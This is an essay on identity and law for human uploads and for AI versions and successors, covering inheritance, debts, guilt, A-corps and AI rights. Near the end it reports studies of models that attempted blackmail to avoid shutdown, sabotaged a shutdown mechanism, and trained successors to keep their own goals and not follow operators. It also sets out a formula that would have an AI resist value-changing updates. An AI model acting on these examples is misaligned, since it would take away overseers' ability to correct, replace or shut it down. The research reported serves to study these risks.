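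Joint ownership would probably work well for the first few weeks, while A and B still agreed about nearly everything, but less well once A wanted to sell Mara's house and B wanted to live in it. Either might also be able to empty a shared account.

A court would give nothing to either copy if it held that only Mara could keep her property and that neither copy is Mara if the two tie, as on the closest-continuer theory. The charity and the heirs would then share the 810,000. This rule would give Mara's nephew a strong reason to pay a technician to run a second copy.

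If Mara left no valid instructions, fixing equal shares at each branching seems the best rule for dividing money. The court can apply it without deciding which copy, if either, is Mara.

### Why a closer comparison may not help

Shkrob's framework describes a condition under which no examination, however careful, can reveal which copy was the better continuation of Mara.

Shkrob models a history as a series of states joined by modifications, such as copying, retraining or shutting down. He tracks "continuations", such as Mara's honesty or her authority over an account, from state to state. After each modification, a continuation may have no descendants, one or several. (Shkrob uses a relation because a function would have to return exactly one.) A continuation is "preserved" along a history if it has exactly one descendant at every stage and "dead" once it has none. It is "diluted" if it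 always has at least one and at some stage has more. A and B may each be as honest as Mara was, so dilution doesn't imply weakening.

Recognition is a separate decision. A rule of recognition marks each descendant as recognised, excluded or undecided. Shkrob calls a rule structural if it uses only the facts in the description of the case and ignores arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B". His result about such rules goes roughly like this:

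1. Suppose we can swap A and B throughout the description without changing any fact in it.
2. A structural rule gives the same answer for any two things that such a swap exchanges.
3. So it recognises both copies, excludes both or leaves both undecided.
4. If exactly one copy must inherit, no structural rule can say which.

Shkrob illustrates this with the polynomial x² + 1. It can't be factored over the real numbers, but over the complex numbers, where i² = −1, it equals (x − i)(x + i). One polynomial therefore has two descendants, with the roots i and −i. Replacing i with −i everywhere swaps the two factors but leaves x² + 1 and the rules of arithmetic unchanged. Mathematicians can call either root "the" square root of −1, but they have no algebraic reason to prefer one.

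The theorem assumes that the copies are exactly symmetric under the description used, including anything it contains about their later lives. If A later loses its memory in an accident and B does not, a description that includes the accident distinguishes them. Copies that are symmetric under one description may also not be symmetric under a more detailed one. The theorem does not show that only one copy may inherit. Shkrob says that this is a normative premise, which someone has to add. Without it, a court can treat the copies alike by giving them equal shares, joint ownership or nothing.

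Mara's choice and the lot both get round the theorem by bringing in something from outside, a note naming the left-hand machine in the first case and a coin toss in the second. A court could also look for a finer difference between the copies, such as A waking one second before B. That would break the symmetry, but few people would think that waking a second earlier was worth 810,000. As Shkrob points out, a more detailed description doesn't by itself justify preferring one descendant.

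He applies the result to a case where two copies replace an AI agent with delegated authority, but only one of them can use that authority. A rule could give the authority to the copy named in a deployment record. An auditor could then confirm from the order of events that someone chose that copy, and when, but couldn't find anything in the structure that favoured it.

A rule that each original must have exactly one heir can be impossible to satisfy, even when there is no symmetry between the successors. Suppose three originals have three successors between them, A, B and C. The first original continues in A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. If a court recognises only one successor, one original has no heir. If it recognises two, one original has two heirs, and if it recognises all three, every original has two.

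### Votes and monthly payments

Mara's estate is worth 810,000 however many copies share it, but copying can multiply entitlements that a state gives to each person. If Mara had one vote and a monthly payment of 1,000, nine copies with the same entitlements would together have nine votes and 9,000 a month.

If the budget is fixed, everyone else bears the cost. Suppose a country of one million people pays each person 1,000 a month. If 1% of them each make 999 copies, the population rises to 10.99 million and the payment falls to about 91, so the 99% who made no copies lose more than nine-tenths of their payment.

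In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that fast-multiplying digital minds could soon exhaust the funds for a universal basic income. An equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live on. If the state instead tried to give everyone an equal benefit, most of the money would go to digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. They think avoiding this would require either favouring humans over digital minds with at least equal moral status and greater need, or restricting how fast digital minds reproduce.

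They test such restrictions by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same powers. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit how many each person could have. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, a person who made copies might have to share her own vote with them.

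A shared vote works best on the day the copies wake, when A and B still have the same values. They would probably vote the same way, so giving each a full vote would in effect double the weight of Mara's opinions. After twenty years apart, they may disagree about most things, but B would still have only half a vote for life because of a decision Mara made before B existed. Bonds and quotas seem fairer because they restrict the person who chooses to make copies.

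Sharing a payment is harder to defend than sharing a vote, because each copy has its own needs. If running an upload costs 600 a month and two copies split a monthly payment of 1,000, each gets 500 and neither can keep running. The claim to support comes from standing, and B has as much standing as A.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that beings with the same functions and conscious experience should have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. The law might, for example, limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the reason for making them. This could well be necessary, but it would penalise copies that had broken no law.

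### Debts, promises and guilt

Copying could also multiply burdens or make them disappear. Suppose Mara forged a signature and was about to stand trial when the scan destroyed her. Under a theory of identity in which neither A nor B is Mara, neither of them deserves punishment if only the forger does. Anyone with access to a scanner and two computers could then avoid conviction by being copied.

In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, Walker (2020) argues that there are good moral reasons to think any theory of personal identity that rules out branching is deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment. He also rejects Lewis's view that two people had shared Mara's body all along. His own account distinguishes a type from its tokens. A novel is a type and each printed copy is a token, so two copies are different objects but the same novel.

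Walker had already applied the distinction between type and token to people in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011). He imagines aliens who offer you a lost Shakespeare play, either as Shakespeare's own manuscript with the last two pages missing or as an assistant's complete copy. Walker would choose the copy, because the play matters more than the handwriting. He then supposes you will have a severe stroke tonight unless the aliens replace you with a healthy replica. Most people he had asked preferred that the replica survive, because it would keep more of their memory and personality. He concluded that uploading preserves the type but not the token.

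On this account, A and B can both be Mara in the sense that they are two different tokens of the same type. This avoids the contradiction in the fission argument without making either copy's guilt depend on whether the other exists.

But sharing a type can't be enough for guilt. Suppose a technician scans Mara on Monday, Mara forges the signature on Tuesday, and a copy made from Monday's scan wakes on Wednesday. The copy is almost exactly like the forger, but it comes from Mara as she was before the crime. A court should ask both whether the copy is like Mara and whether it comes from her as she was after the forgery.

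Being descended from Mara doesn't determine how much each copy owes. Mara borrowed 90,000 once, so her creditors should get 90,000 once, however many copies accept that they are Mara. The simplest way to ensure this is to pay them before the copies receive anything. If a debt is discovered later, the court could charge each copy 45,000, but the creditor would lose half if B had already spent its share. The court could instead let the creditor collect the whole debt from either copy, and let a copy that paid it all recover 45,000 from the other. This is safer for the creditor, who had no say in whether Mara copied herself.

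Promises vary more. If Mara promised to repaint a friend's fence, the promise is kept once either copy has painted it. If she promised never to reveal the friend's secret, both copies have to keep quiet. If she promised a tenth of her estate, each copy can give a tenth of her 405,000, which comes to 81,000 in all, the same as a tenth of 810,000. Marriage is harder, because neither copy can fulfil it on the other's behalf. Ulrich suggests that all the copies might be equally married to the spouse, or that only the one with unbroken spatial continuity might be. No copy has that continuity when the scan destroys the original. He also asks which copies would be married to each other if both spouses had copied themselves.

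Guilt raises a problem that debt does not. If the forgery deserved two years in prison, imprisoning both copies for two years each would mean four years of punishment for one crime, and with nine copies it would be eighteen. But if the court divided the sentence, nine copies would serve less than three months each, and copying would become an easy way to avoid punishment. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* discusses this puzzle, starting from the common belief that people who culpably do very bad things deserve to be punished for them.

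The answer depends partly on what punishment is for. If the aim is to protect the public, the court has to consider each copy separately, because a copy that regrets the forgery may pose less danger than one that doesn't. If the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, A's existence doesn't seem to reduce what B deserves, since both remember the forgery and both woke with the contempt that led to it. Deterrence is also difficult, because Mara might not mind if A went to prison as long as B was free to spend the money. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar worry about groups of minds that will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and suggest that penalties might have to target the goal or whoever made the minds.

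Sebo's *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) offers a way to hold the copies responsible without claiming that either is Mara. He argues that even if we are not the same agents over time, we can still be complicit in our past acts, open to criticism for them or liable for them. He models responsibility for one's own past on responsibility between different people. A court using this approach could make both copies compensate the victim while leaving open whether either deserved prison. This seems more useful than a single verdict of guilty or not guilty, because the victim's claim to compensation doesn't depend on whether either copy is Mara.

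### When one copy has more of the original

If the scanner leaves some of Mara's memories out of B, the copies no longer have equal claims on every measure. It might then seem natural to divide the estate according to how much of Mara each copy has. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes a formula that gives a score of this kind, but the formula is meant to work out what an agent has reason to care about.

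In Hendrycks's view, an agent should add up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how connected each individual is to the agent's own pattern of traits, relationships and memories. He writes this as

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is the wellbeing of individual i and c(i) is that individual's connectedness to the pattern. An egoist would give itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian would give every sentient creature a weight of 1. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between.

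He measures connectedness with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit among contributors. In the simple case where the pattern consists of separate pieces of information, the method divides each piece's credit equally among the individuals that carry it. Suppose Mara's pattern has 10 equal units. Copies A and B both hold the same 6, and A alone holds the other 4. A's score is (6 ÷ 2 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.7, and B's is (6 ÷ 2) ÷ 10 = 0.3. By this measure, Mara would have more reason to care about a benefit to A than about an equal benefit to B.

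#### Copying, forking and updating

Hendrycks considers an AI that makes a thousand identical copies of itself for a task and then shuts down 999 of them. Each copy has a weight of 0.001 while they are all running, and the last one left has a weight of 1. If all the copies were doing equally well, the shutdown doesn't change S. Hendrycks compares the shutdown to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact, and says that deleting the copies is much closer to closing browser tabs than to killing a thousand people.

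The comparison is less convincing if the copies are conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. A thousand happy copies would then have a thousand times as much happiness as one. Hendrycks's formula may describe what the AI has reason to want for itself, but it doesn't show that the 999 copies had no claim of their own to keep running.

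Hendrycks's conclusion also changes once the copies have separate experiences, which he calls forking. Suppose A and B start with the same 10 units, so that from A's point of view each has a weight of 0.5. If A then gains 10 units of its own, its pattern has 20, and the weights become 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If it gains 90 instead, they become 0.95 and 0.05. He therefore thinks it is better to merge or delete temporary copies early, before they develop their own histories and perhaps a reason to resist deletion.

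Hendrycks similarly considers an update growth if it adds abilities but keeps an AI's character and memories. He considers it destruction followed by replacement if it overwrites the AI's character or wipes its long-term memory. If an update erased 7 of 10 units that nothing else carried, only 0.3 of the old pattern would be left. He expects an AI following his formula to welcome the first kind of update and strongly resist the second.

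#### Why the scores should not divide the estate

The formula behind the scores for A and B counts information, and the amount of information in something is a poor guide to how much it matters. A's extra 4 units might be the layout of every supermarket Mara had ever visited, while the 6 units the copies share include all her values. A test of continuity of values would then rank the copies equally. But because the scores add up to 1, they look like shares, and dividing the 810,000 that way would give A 567,000 and B 243,000.

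Using the scores would also bring back the reward for copying. Suppose A makes an exact duplicate of itself. Three individuals now share the 6 common units, and A and its duplicate share the other 4, so they score 0.4 each and B scores 0.2. A's side has gone from 0.7 to 0.8 of the estate, and B has lost 81,000. The formula divides the credit for duplicated information among everyone who has it, so each duplicate of A reduces B's share.

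Sharing memories would also change how the money is divided. If A told B everything B had forgotten, and this counted as giving B the missing units, each would score 0.5 and A would lose 162,000. A would therefore have a good reason to withhold those memories from B. People who had known Mara would also have a claim, since Hendrycks's formula covers every being with wellbeing. If her sister carried 2 of the units that both copies hold, all three would share the credit for them, and the sister would be due 54,000 for remembering the childhood she shared with Mara.

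Mara could still use the formula to decide what to put in her will. If she cared more about A because it would remember more of her life, she could leave it more money, just as she could favour one niece over another.

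## Copies, versions and successors of AI systems

When a developer replaces the AI agent that managed Mara's money, no court has to divide an estate, because Mara is alive and still owns everything. But it is harder to say what the new version would continue than it was in Mara's own case. A person has one body and one memory, so people who disagree about whether that person survived still know what they are asking about. Mara's agent was a set of weights running on several machines, with a name, a manner of speaking and a folder of notes about her, and a developer can keep any of these and discard the rest.

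### What the original could be

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several views about what, if anything, in a language model we should treat as an individual with a mind. On one view, it is the model itself, meaning the abstract function that its architecture and weights define. Everyone whose agent ran on the same model, including Mara and her creditors, would then be dealing with the same individual. Chalmers rejects this view, partly because one model behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it.

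Identifying the individual with the hardware works no better. A data centre in New York may process the first message of a conversation, one in Texas the second and one in California the third, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. If the hardware were the individual, Mara could have spoken to three agents in one conversation, each of which was also talking to other people.

Beckmann and Butlin think a stronger candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs through one conversation, on whatever hardware. This view has an awkward result when a service switches models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one built for reasoning. Mara's agent would end at the switch, and a different one would answer her next question. Chalmers avoids this by choosing the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from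 the one before.

Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks what happens inside the model. The model stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to process later tokens, which links the later tokens to the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, which they describe as at least 20 times smaller than the leading systems, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 of these links, each carrying 128 numbers. They think the links resemble the psychological connections that make someone the same person over time.

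These links matter more for a change of model than for a pause. A model's weights and the transcript together determine what it stores, so if someone saves both, the same model can rebuild the links by rereading the conversation. A different model would build different links from the same words.

Two more candidates for the individual are based on personas. A language model can play many characters, and developers train it to play one by default, usually a helpful assistant with a name. The individual might be the stretch of a conversation in which a model keeps up one persona, or everything that one model does in that persona across all its conversations. Both views assume that personas have fairly sharp and stable boundaries inside the model, and the evidence for that is preliminary.

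*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) distinguishes a recognisable character from whatever bears it. A user can think an unfamiliar answer is typical of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without knowing what produced it. Loi compares this to recognising David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo, which a good imitator could also have played. Different systems can therefore have the same character, and a system can continue to exist after its character changes. Loi acknowledges that careful tests might show that users recognise only a stereotype.

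The need for coherent values weakens the case for some of these candidates. A model that plays a saint in one conversation and a swindler in the next has no settled values for a successor to continue. A persona may have settled values, and so may an agent made up of a model, its instructions, memory files and tools. *The Artificial Self* treats this larger system as one of six possible boundaries for an AI's self, and the whole line of models as another. Mara would probably choose the larger system because it includes the notes recording her ban on tobacco shares, while the developer's archivist would probably choose the weights. Both could be right about what they need to keep, so anyone who claims that a new version continues the old one should say which candidate they mean.

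### What each kind of change keeps

The usual ways of producing a successor preserve different things.

| Change | Weights | Memory | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | The same | The same, if someone also copies the files and conversations | The same at first |
| Fine-tuning | Altered | Notes can stay in place | Often similar, but sometimes very different |
| Distillation | New | None, unless someone moves the files | Imitated where the teacher's outputs showed them |
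| Moving memory to a new model | Different | The written record | Those of the new model, which can read about the old one's |
| New model, old name | Different | Whatever the developer carries over | Whatever the developer trained |

Without the notes and saved conversations, an exact copy of the weights has the general dispositions of Mara's agent but no information about Mara, so it is not yet a copy of the agent. Moving the notes to a different model preserves the written information but not the old model's dispositions. The new model can read in the notes that Mara wants no tobacco shares, but if the old one had also learned to avoid firms that supply tobacco companies and never wrote this down, the new one has to infer it.

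Fine-tuning can change more than the developer intended. Beckmann and Butlin describe emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave like an evil character on unrelated subjects. A developer who fine-tuned Mara's agent for a new job would be wise to check that it was still honest in its old ones.

An AI system can keep the same name and interface while its disposition changes noticeably. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites OpenAI's April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, which made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and negative emotions. OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted the rewards in training, which included user feedback.

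Cases like these show that values can change between versions, and that a little training can change them a lot, but not how often ordinary updates do this. An update might leave an agent's values almost unchanged, but Mara would have to test the new version to find out.

#### Whether a new version's values can descend from the old

A strict reading of the rule against values replaced from outside would disqualify nearly every new version of an AI, because developers change an AI's values through training, which is also how they instilled the old ones. A more useful question, as with Mara, is whether the earlier values helped bring about the later ones.

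Distillation does better on that test than it first appears to. The student has new weights, but it refuses tobacco shares because the teacher refused them, and a different teacher would have produced a different student. If the developer instead trains a new model from scratch, using the same written policy that it used for the old one, the two may match perfectly. But the new model's values don't descend from the old one's, just as the like-minded stranger's values don't descend from Mara's.

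Mara may not care about the difference. An upload of Mara needs some link to her because it claims what was hers. An agent only acts on her authority, which she can give to anything she trusts. If the new model reliably refuses tobacco shares, it hardly harms her that the refusals come from a policy document. Whether the new agent descends from the old one matters more if the old agent had something of its own to pass on, such as a claim to go on existing, or if nobody can observe the new agent well enough to check its values directly.

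### Who holds what an AI agent uses

AI agents generally own nothing at present. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who writes that the law does not treat them as "rights-bearing or responsibility-bearing entities". The money an agent spends and the machines it runs on belong to its user or to a company. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that expressly deny legal personhood to AI.

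Company law comes closest to an exception. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, companies that members can govern through an algorithm. Such a company can own property, but the software that runs it does not become the owner. Delaware still requires a corporation's directors to be human.

### Counting agents by their goals

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, think the law will soon need a better way to tell AI agents apart. They imagine a man who lets an AI agent improve his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of them used a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

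They separate two problems, thin identity and thick identity. Thin identity means tying each AI action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity means sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved.

Thin identity isn't enough, they argue, because the responsible human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful owner can't watch every decision, and an agent that needed constant watching would be of little use. They compare this with a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Holding Walmart liable too might be right, but a law that could punish only Walmart would do nothing to deter the employee, who is best placed to prevent the killings. AI agents pursue goals and adjust to obstacles and costs, so a penalty that takes away resources they need should affect what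 they do, even if they aren't conscious and don't feel fear.

#### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why identification should follow goals. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law needs to tell them apart.

Suppose that each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on. She may also give Betty all her property so that no court can seize it. The law now has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both, even though their bodies are as separate as before and only the structure of their goals has changed.

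Two agents may describe their goals in the same words even when those goals have different structures. Some goals are indexical, meaning they are achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. If you want to climb Kilimanjaro, you won't be satisfied when your friend climbs it. An AI trained to be helpful might want users to get help from anyone, or it might want to be the one that helps, in which case its exact copies are its rivals.

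An AI system might see its successor as a competitor even if an examiner found that the successor valued everything the original did, which complicates any test of values.

#### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. They don't ask courts to read an agent's goals from its weights, because nobody can yet do that reliably. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would normally risk only what they put in, although courts could make them pay more in cases such as fraud.

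A company's owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, and the law treats anything signed with that key as the company's act. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as permission to inspect settings but not change them, or to spend up to $100. A bank would check each permission against a public register, without needing to know whether it had dealt with the same AI the day before.

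Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to turn into coherent agents in roughly the following way.

1. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal.
2. It can use them through the A-corp only if it has permission.
3. A manager that gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals is likely to lose the company's resources.
4. So managers will share real power only with AIs that they expect to share their goals.
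5. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money and close.
6. The companies that survive will each act as though they had one set of goals.

Under this scheme, the legal test for a successor is whether it holds the key. Continuity of values gives a manager a reason to trust the successor but is no longer a legal test. The company can outlast every AI that runs it, just as an ordinary company outlasts its staff, and it keeps its property and debts throughout.

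The last two steps are the least certain. Ordinary companies can survive for decades with managers who want different things, especially if they have little competition. The human owner also has the final say, and Arbel and colleagues concede that he might withdraw all the money and close the company if the AI's private goals diverged from his own. Competition may therefore favour AIs that keep their owners happy more than it favours AIs with coherent goals.

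A more serious worry is that a dangerous AI could use an A-corp to build up resources while behaving well, and then misuse them. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would want resources anyway, and that a court can at least see and confiscate what a registered company holds. This reply holds if the AI keeps its money in the company. They also think the law would eventually have to make registration compulsory, partly because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check beforehand whether the AI was registered.

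#### Two agents with separate accounts

Suppose two agents have the same weights and goals. One runs Mara's A-corp, which holds 150,000, and the other runs her neighbour's, which holds 500,000. Like the second pair of twins, both agents want their clients to prosper and don't mind which client does. Mara's agent then causes 200,000 of damage.

If the law treats the two as one agent because they share goals, the victim recovers everything, but the neighbour pays 50,000 for something his agent had no part in. If it treats them as separate because they have separate accounts, the neighbour keeps his money and the victim is 50,000 short. Mara's agent could increase that shortfall by sending 100,000 to the neighbour's company before the judgment, which would leave only 50,000 for the victim unless the court reversed the payment. Courts already have rules for undoing transfers that cheat creditors,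 and they would need them often.

The example shows the limits of identifying agents by their goals. A court can use shared goals to judge whom a penalty is likely to influence and when to suspect collusion, but not to decide which money belongs to whom. For the same reason, if Mara's agent shut down, the neighbour's agent would have no right to run her account just because it had the same goals. It might be an excellent replacement, but Mara would have to appoint it.

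### A right to continue, and promises to retired models

An A-corp has no right to go on existing, since a state can dissolve the companies it creates. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider what would follow if some future AI were a natural person, with basic rights that a state recognises but does not grant. Their possible criteria for natural personhood include reasoning, autonomy, lasting identity, consciousness and the ability to keep promises. They don't think today's language models qualify, and they don't recommend building an AI that would.

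One proposed working hypothesis is that such an AI would have a right to continuity of existence, comparable to the human right to life. This right would protect the AI from permanent deletion and let it keep a persistent state and a single, unified identity. It might also include access to the energy the AI needs to run.

Alexander and Simon argue that this right is compatible with a compulsory off-switch. If the authorities suspend a dangerous AI and store its weights and state, they restrict its liberty, as quarantine restricts a person's, but do not end its existence. A board of humans and AIs would then review the case, and an agent the AI had named in advance would speak for it. Further reviews would have to follow at intervals, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion.

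Whether a suspended AI still exists depends on what the AI is. If it is an instance, as Hao and Ho define the term, switching it off ends it. Alexander and Simon object, with good reason, that computers work in cycles and so are always pausing, and that switching a computer off only makes one pause longer than usual.

Retraining is harder for them. They suggest that a court might order it for a harmful AI, as courts sometimes order psychiatric treatment for people. But retraining could remove the AI's values while preserving the machine, the name and most of the memories. They recognise the danger of brainwashing and hope the law could distinguish it from education. Their proposed right covers the "integrity and autonomy" of the AI's identity, which might rule out the worst cases, but anyone applying it would have to decide how much an AI's values can change before it is no longer the same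 AI.

The right would also concern standing and not title, so it would give an AI no claim to Mara's 900,000.

No law requires developers to keep retired models, but in November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Alexander and Simon report that Anthropic gave the models' welfare as a reason. Arbel and colleagues quote another reason, the risk that models will act to avoid shutdown.

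Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise can reassure a model only if it cares about its weights. A model that cared about finishing a particular piece of work would get little comfort from having its weights archived. They compare stored weights to DNA in a test tube, which does nothing until somebody uses it. In Mara's case, the archive would preserve the model her agent ran on, but the notes about her would be lost unless somebody saved them separately.

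### Whether models accept a like-minded replacement

If an AI cared only about its goals, it should not object to a replacement that shared them. Tests of how models react to shutdown don't usually separate losing the goals from losing the model. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which leading models sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. The researchers designed these situations to create conflict, so the results are a poor guide to how often models would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

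Arbel and colleagues also describe experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. It resisted less when the instruction to allow shutdown referred to "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the instructions said that this was their only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the models could also have been responding to the more dramatic wording.

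In experiments closer to the question, Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B, to give different answers about what "I" refers to. Each version learned one answer from 1,200 short dialogues, either its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then told the models that a maintainer planned to shut them down and give their work either to an exact double or to an unrelated system that would do the job equally well.

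| What training said "I" was | Called the double "me" | Accepted replacement by the double | Accepted replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Before this training, the models almost never regarded an exact double as themselves, and they were slightly more willing to hand over to a stranger than to the double. They showed no sign of treating a like-minded replacement as their own continuation. After training, most versions strongly preferred the double.

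The double shared the original's weights as well as its goals, so these figures don't isolate the effect of being like-minded. Another scenario isolates it better, because the maintainer would replace the model's weights with different ones but leave its goal, preferences and everything else the same. Compared with the untrained models, versions trained to identify with their goal were less likely to object, while those trained to identify with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often. Whether a like-minded replacement counted as survival therefore depended on what the model had been trained to identify with.

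The models also had to decide how to set up a more capable successor. Untrained models made it follow the human operator in 96% of answers. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences trained it as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of answers. When only the successor would be left to carry on the family, goal or preferences they identified with, these versions preserved them in at least 94% of answers. Untrained models did the same in 98% of answers when asked about their preferences.

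That last figure suggests that the model had some wish to pass on its preferences before Hao and Ho's training. If models help build their successors, the new values may descend from the old ones because the old model arranged it. This would satisfy the test of descent, but the operator might not have wanted those values to continue.

Hao and Ho describe their results as stated preferences. The models chose between fixed options in imaginary situations and had no tools to act with, and each version came from a single training run. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to rely on an AI's own opinion about what continues it. Training on 1,200 dialogues raised the share of "that is me" answers from under 1% to 83%, so a developer could train a model to give whichever answer the developer preferred.

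### How users judge a changed agent

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, offers a theory of how users judge whether an updated agent is still the one they knew. The theory concerns robots that people live with for years, and Ru draws on studies of chatbots as related evidence. He suggests that users combine three kinds of information: how they recognise the agent, such as by its voice or way of moving; how it usually behaves, including its goals and apparent values; and what it is to them, including their shared history.

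In Ru's account, users treat some features as better evidence than others of who the agent is, and a strong match in one respect can make up for a change in another. Suppose the new version of Mara's agent has the old one's voice and still refuses tobacco shares, but has forgotten the evening when it helped her choose the hospice. Someone who used the agent only to pay bills wouldn't notice the loss, but Mara might feel that she was talking to a stranger who knew facts about her.

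Ru tested none of this himself, and the evidence he reviews is indirect. He cites 2026 studies by De Freitas and colleagues and by Do and colleagues, which found that users expressed more distress and wanted the earlier versions back when companies changed or disrupted companion services. This shows that users had lost something they valued, but not that they thought the old companion had ceased to exist. In a 2013 experiment, Aylett and colleagues moved an agent between bodies during a short task. The agent's memory of past interactions affected how competent people thought it was, but wasn't enough on its own to make them confident that it was the same agent.

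Ru warns against assuming that people rank an AI's traits as they rank a human's. Strohminger and Nichols found that moral character mattered more than memory when people judged other people, but the owner of an AI companion might care most about shared history, and an investor about reliable refusals. Ru also expects users' judgements to depend on where a change came from and whether they took part in it. Mara might accept a blunter agent as the same one if she had asked it to stop flattering her, but reject it if the developer had made the same change overnight.

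## Consent, instructions and wrongful takeover

Mara might accept a change in her agent if she had asked for it but object to the same change if the developer made it without telling her. Her consent matters at least as much when someone takes over her estate. Two copies could be equally good continuations of her, but if she left her money to one and the other poisoned her to get it, no court would treat their claims alike.

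### What the ordinary rules require

An owner's property can pass to someone else, or come under someone else's management, in a few ways. These differ in detail between countries but are broadly similar across most English-speaking legal systems.

| Route | When it operates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | While Mara is alive | Her intention to give, and a recipient who can own things |
| Will | When she dies | A valid document, and a recipient who can own things |
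| Intestacy (no valid will) | When she dies | A relative on the law's list |
| Trust | During her life or at her death, as she chooses | A trustee who can own things, and usually a beneficiary who can go to court |
| Agency | During her life, until she revokes it or dies | Her authority, which gives the agent no title |

#### The original lives and objects

Suppose Mara gets up unharmed from the scan, and her copy moves 300,000 of her savings to a new account. She is alive, so neither a will nor the intestacy rules apply. She never meant to give the money away, so there was no gift. The copy can't claim to have been managing the money for her, because an agent's authority comes from the owner, and she has refused it. She should get the money back. The copy's sincere belief that the money was its own might be a defence to a charge of theft, but it wouldn't make the copy the owner.

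The answer could change if Mara had signed something before the scan. If she had put 300,000 into an irrevocable trust for the copy, she could not take it back just because she disliked meeting the copy. If she had only promised to give the copy the money, a court would usually let her change her mind.

Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, suggests three arrangements for an original and an upload who exist at the same time. The upload could stay paused until the original dies. It could spend three to five years as a kind of adolescent, with the original countersigning most of what it does. Or it could immediately count as a separate adult, like a grown-up descendant, responsible for its own actions but with no share in the original's copyrights or seats on company boards. The third arrangement fits the ordinary rules best, because it takes nothing from Mara. Muzyka warns against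 making the upload a subordinate who receives all the original's rights when the original dies, since that would give the upload a reason to kill the original.

#### The original named the copy as heir

Now suppose that Mara leaves everything to "the upload made from my scan" and agrees to a scan that destroys her. The will takes effect only if the law counts her as dead. If the law instead counts the upload as Mara, the upload already owns the money. The upload gets the money either way, but it should not be able to use both views, for example by collecting on her life insurance because she was dead and refusing to pay the charity because she was alive.

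The gift would fail if the law didn't let uploads own property. Mara could instead leave the money to a human trustee, with instructions to keep the upload's computer running. An ordinary trust needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court, but many American states make an exception for trusts for the care of pets. A similar exception could allow trusts for the care of uploads.

Appointing the copy as her agent would not help for long, because a power of attorney ends when the person who granted it dies. The copy would lose its authority over her accounts just when it wanted to take her place.

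#### The original left no instructions

If Mara dies without a will, the law gives her estate to her relatives in a fixed order, and no such list includes copies. Muzyka points out that if the law treated the upload as the same person, there would be no inheritance proceedings, because the upload would keep her rights, fortune and debts. So without instructions, the upload's claim depends entirely on whether it is the same person as Mara.

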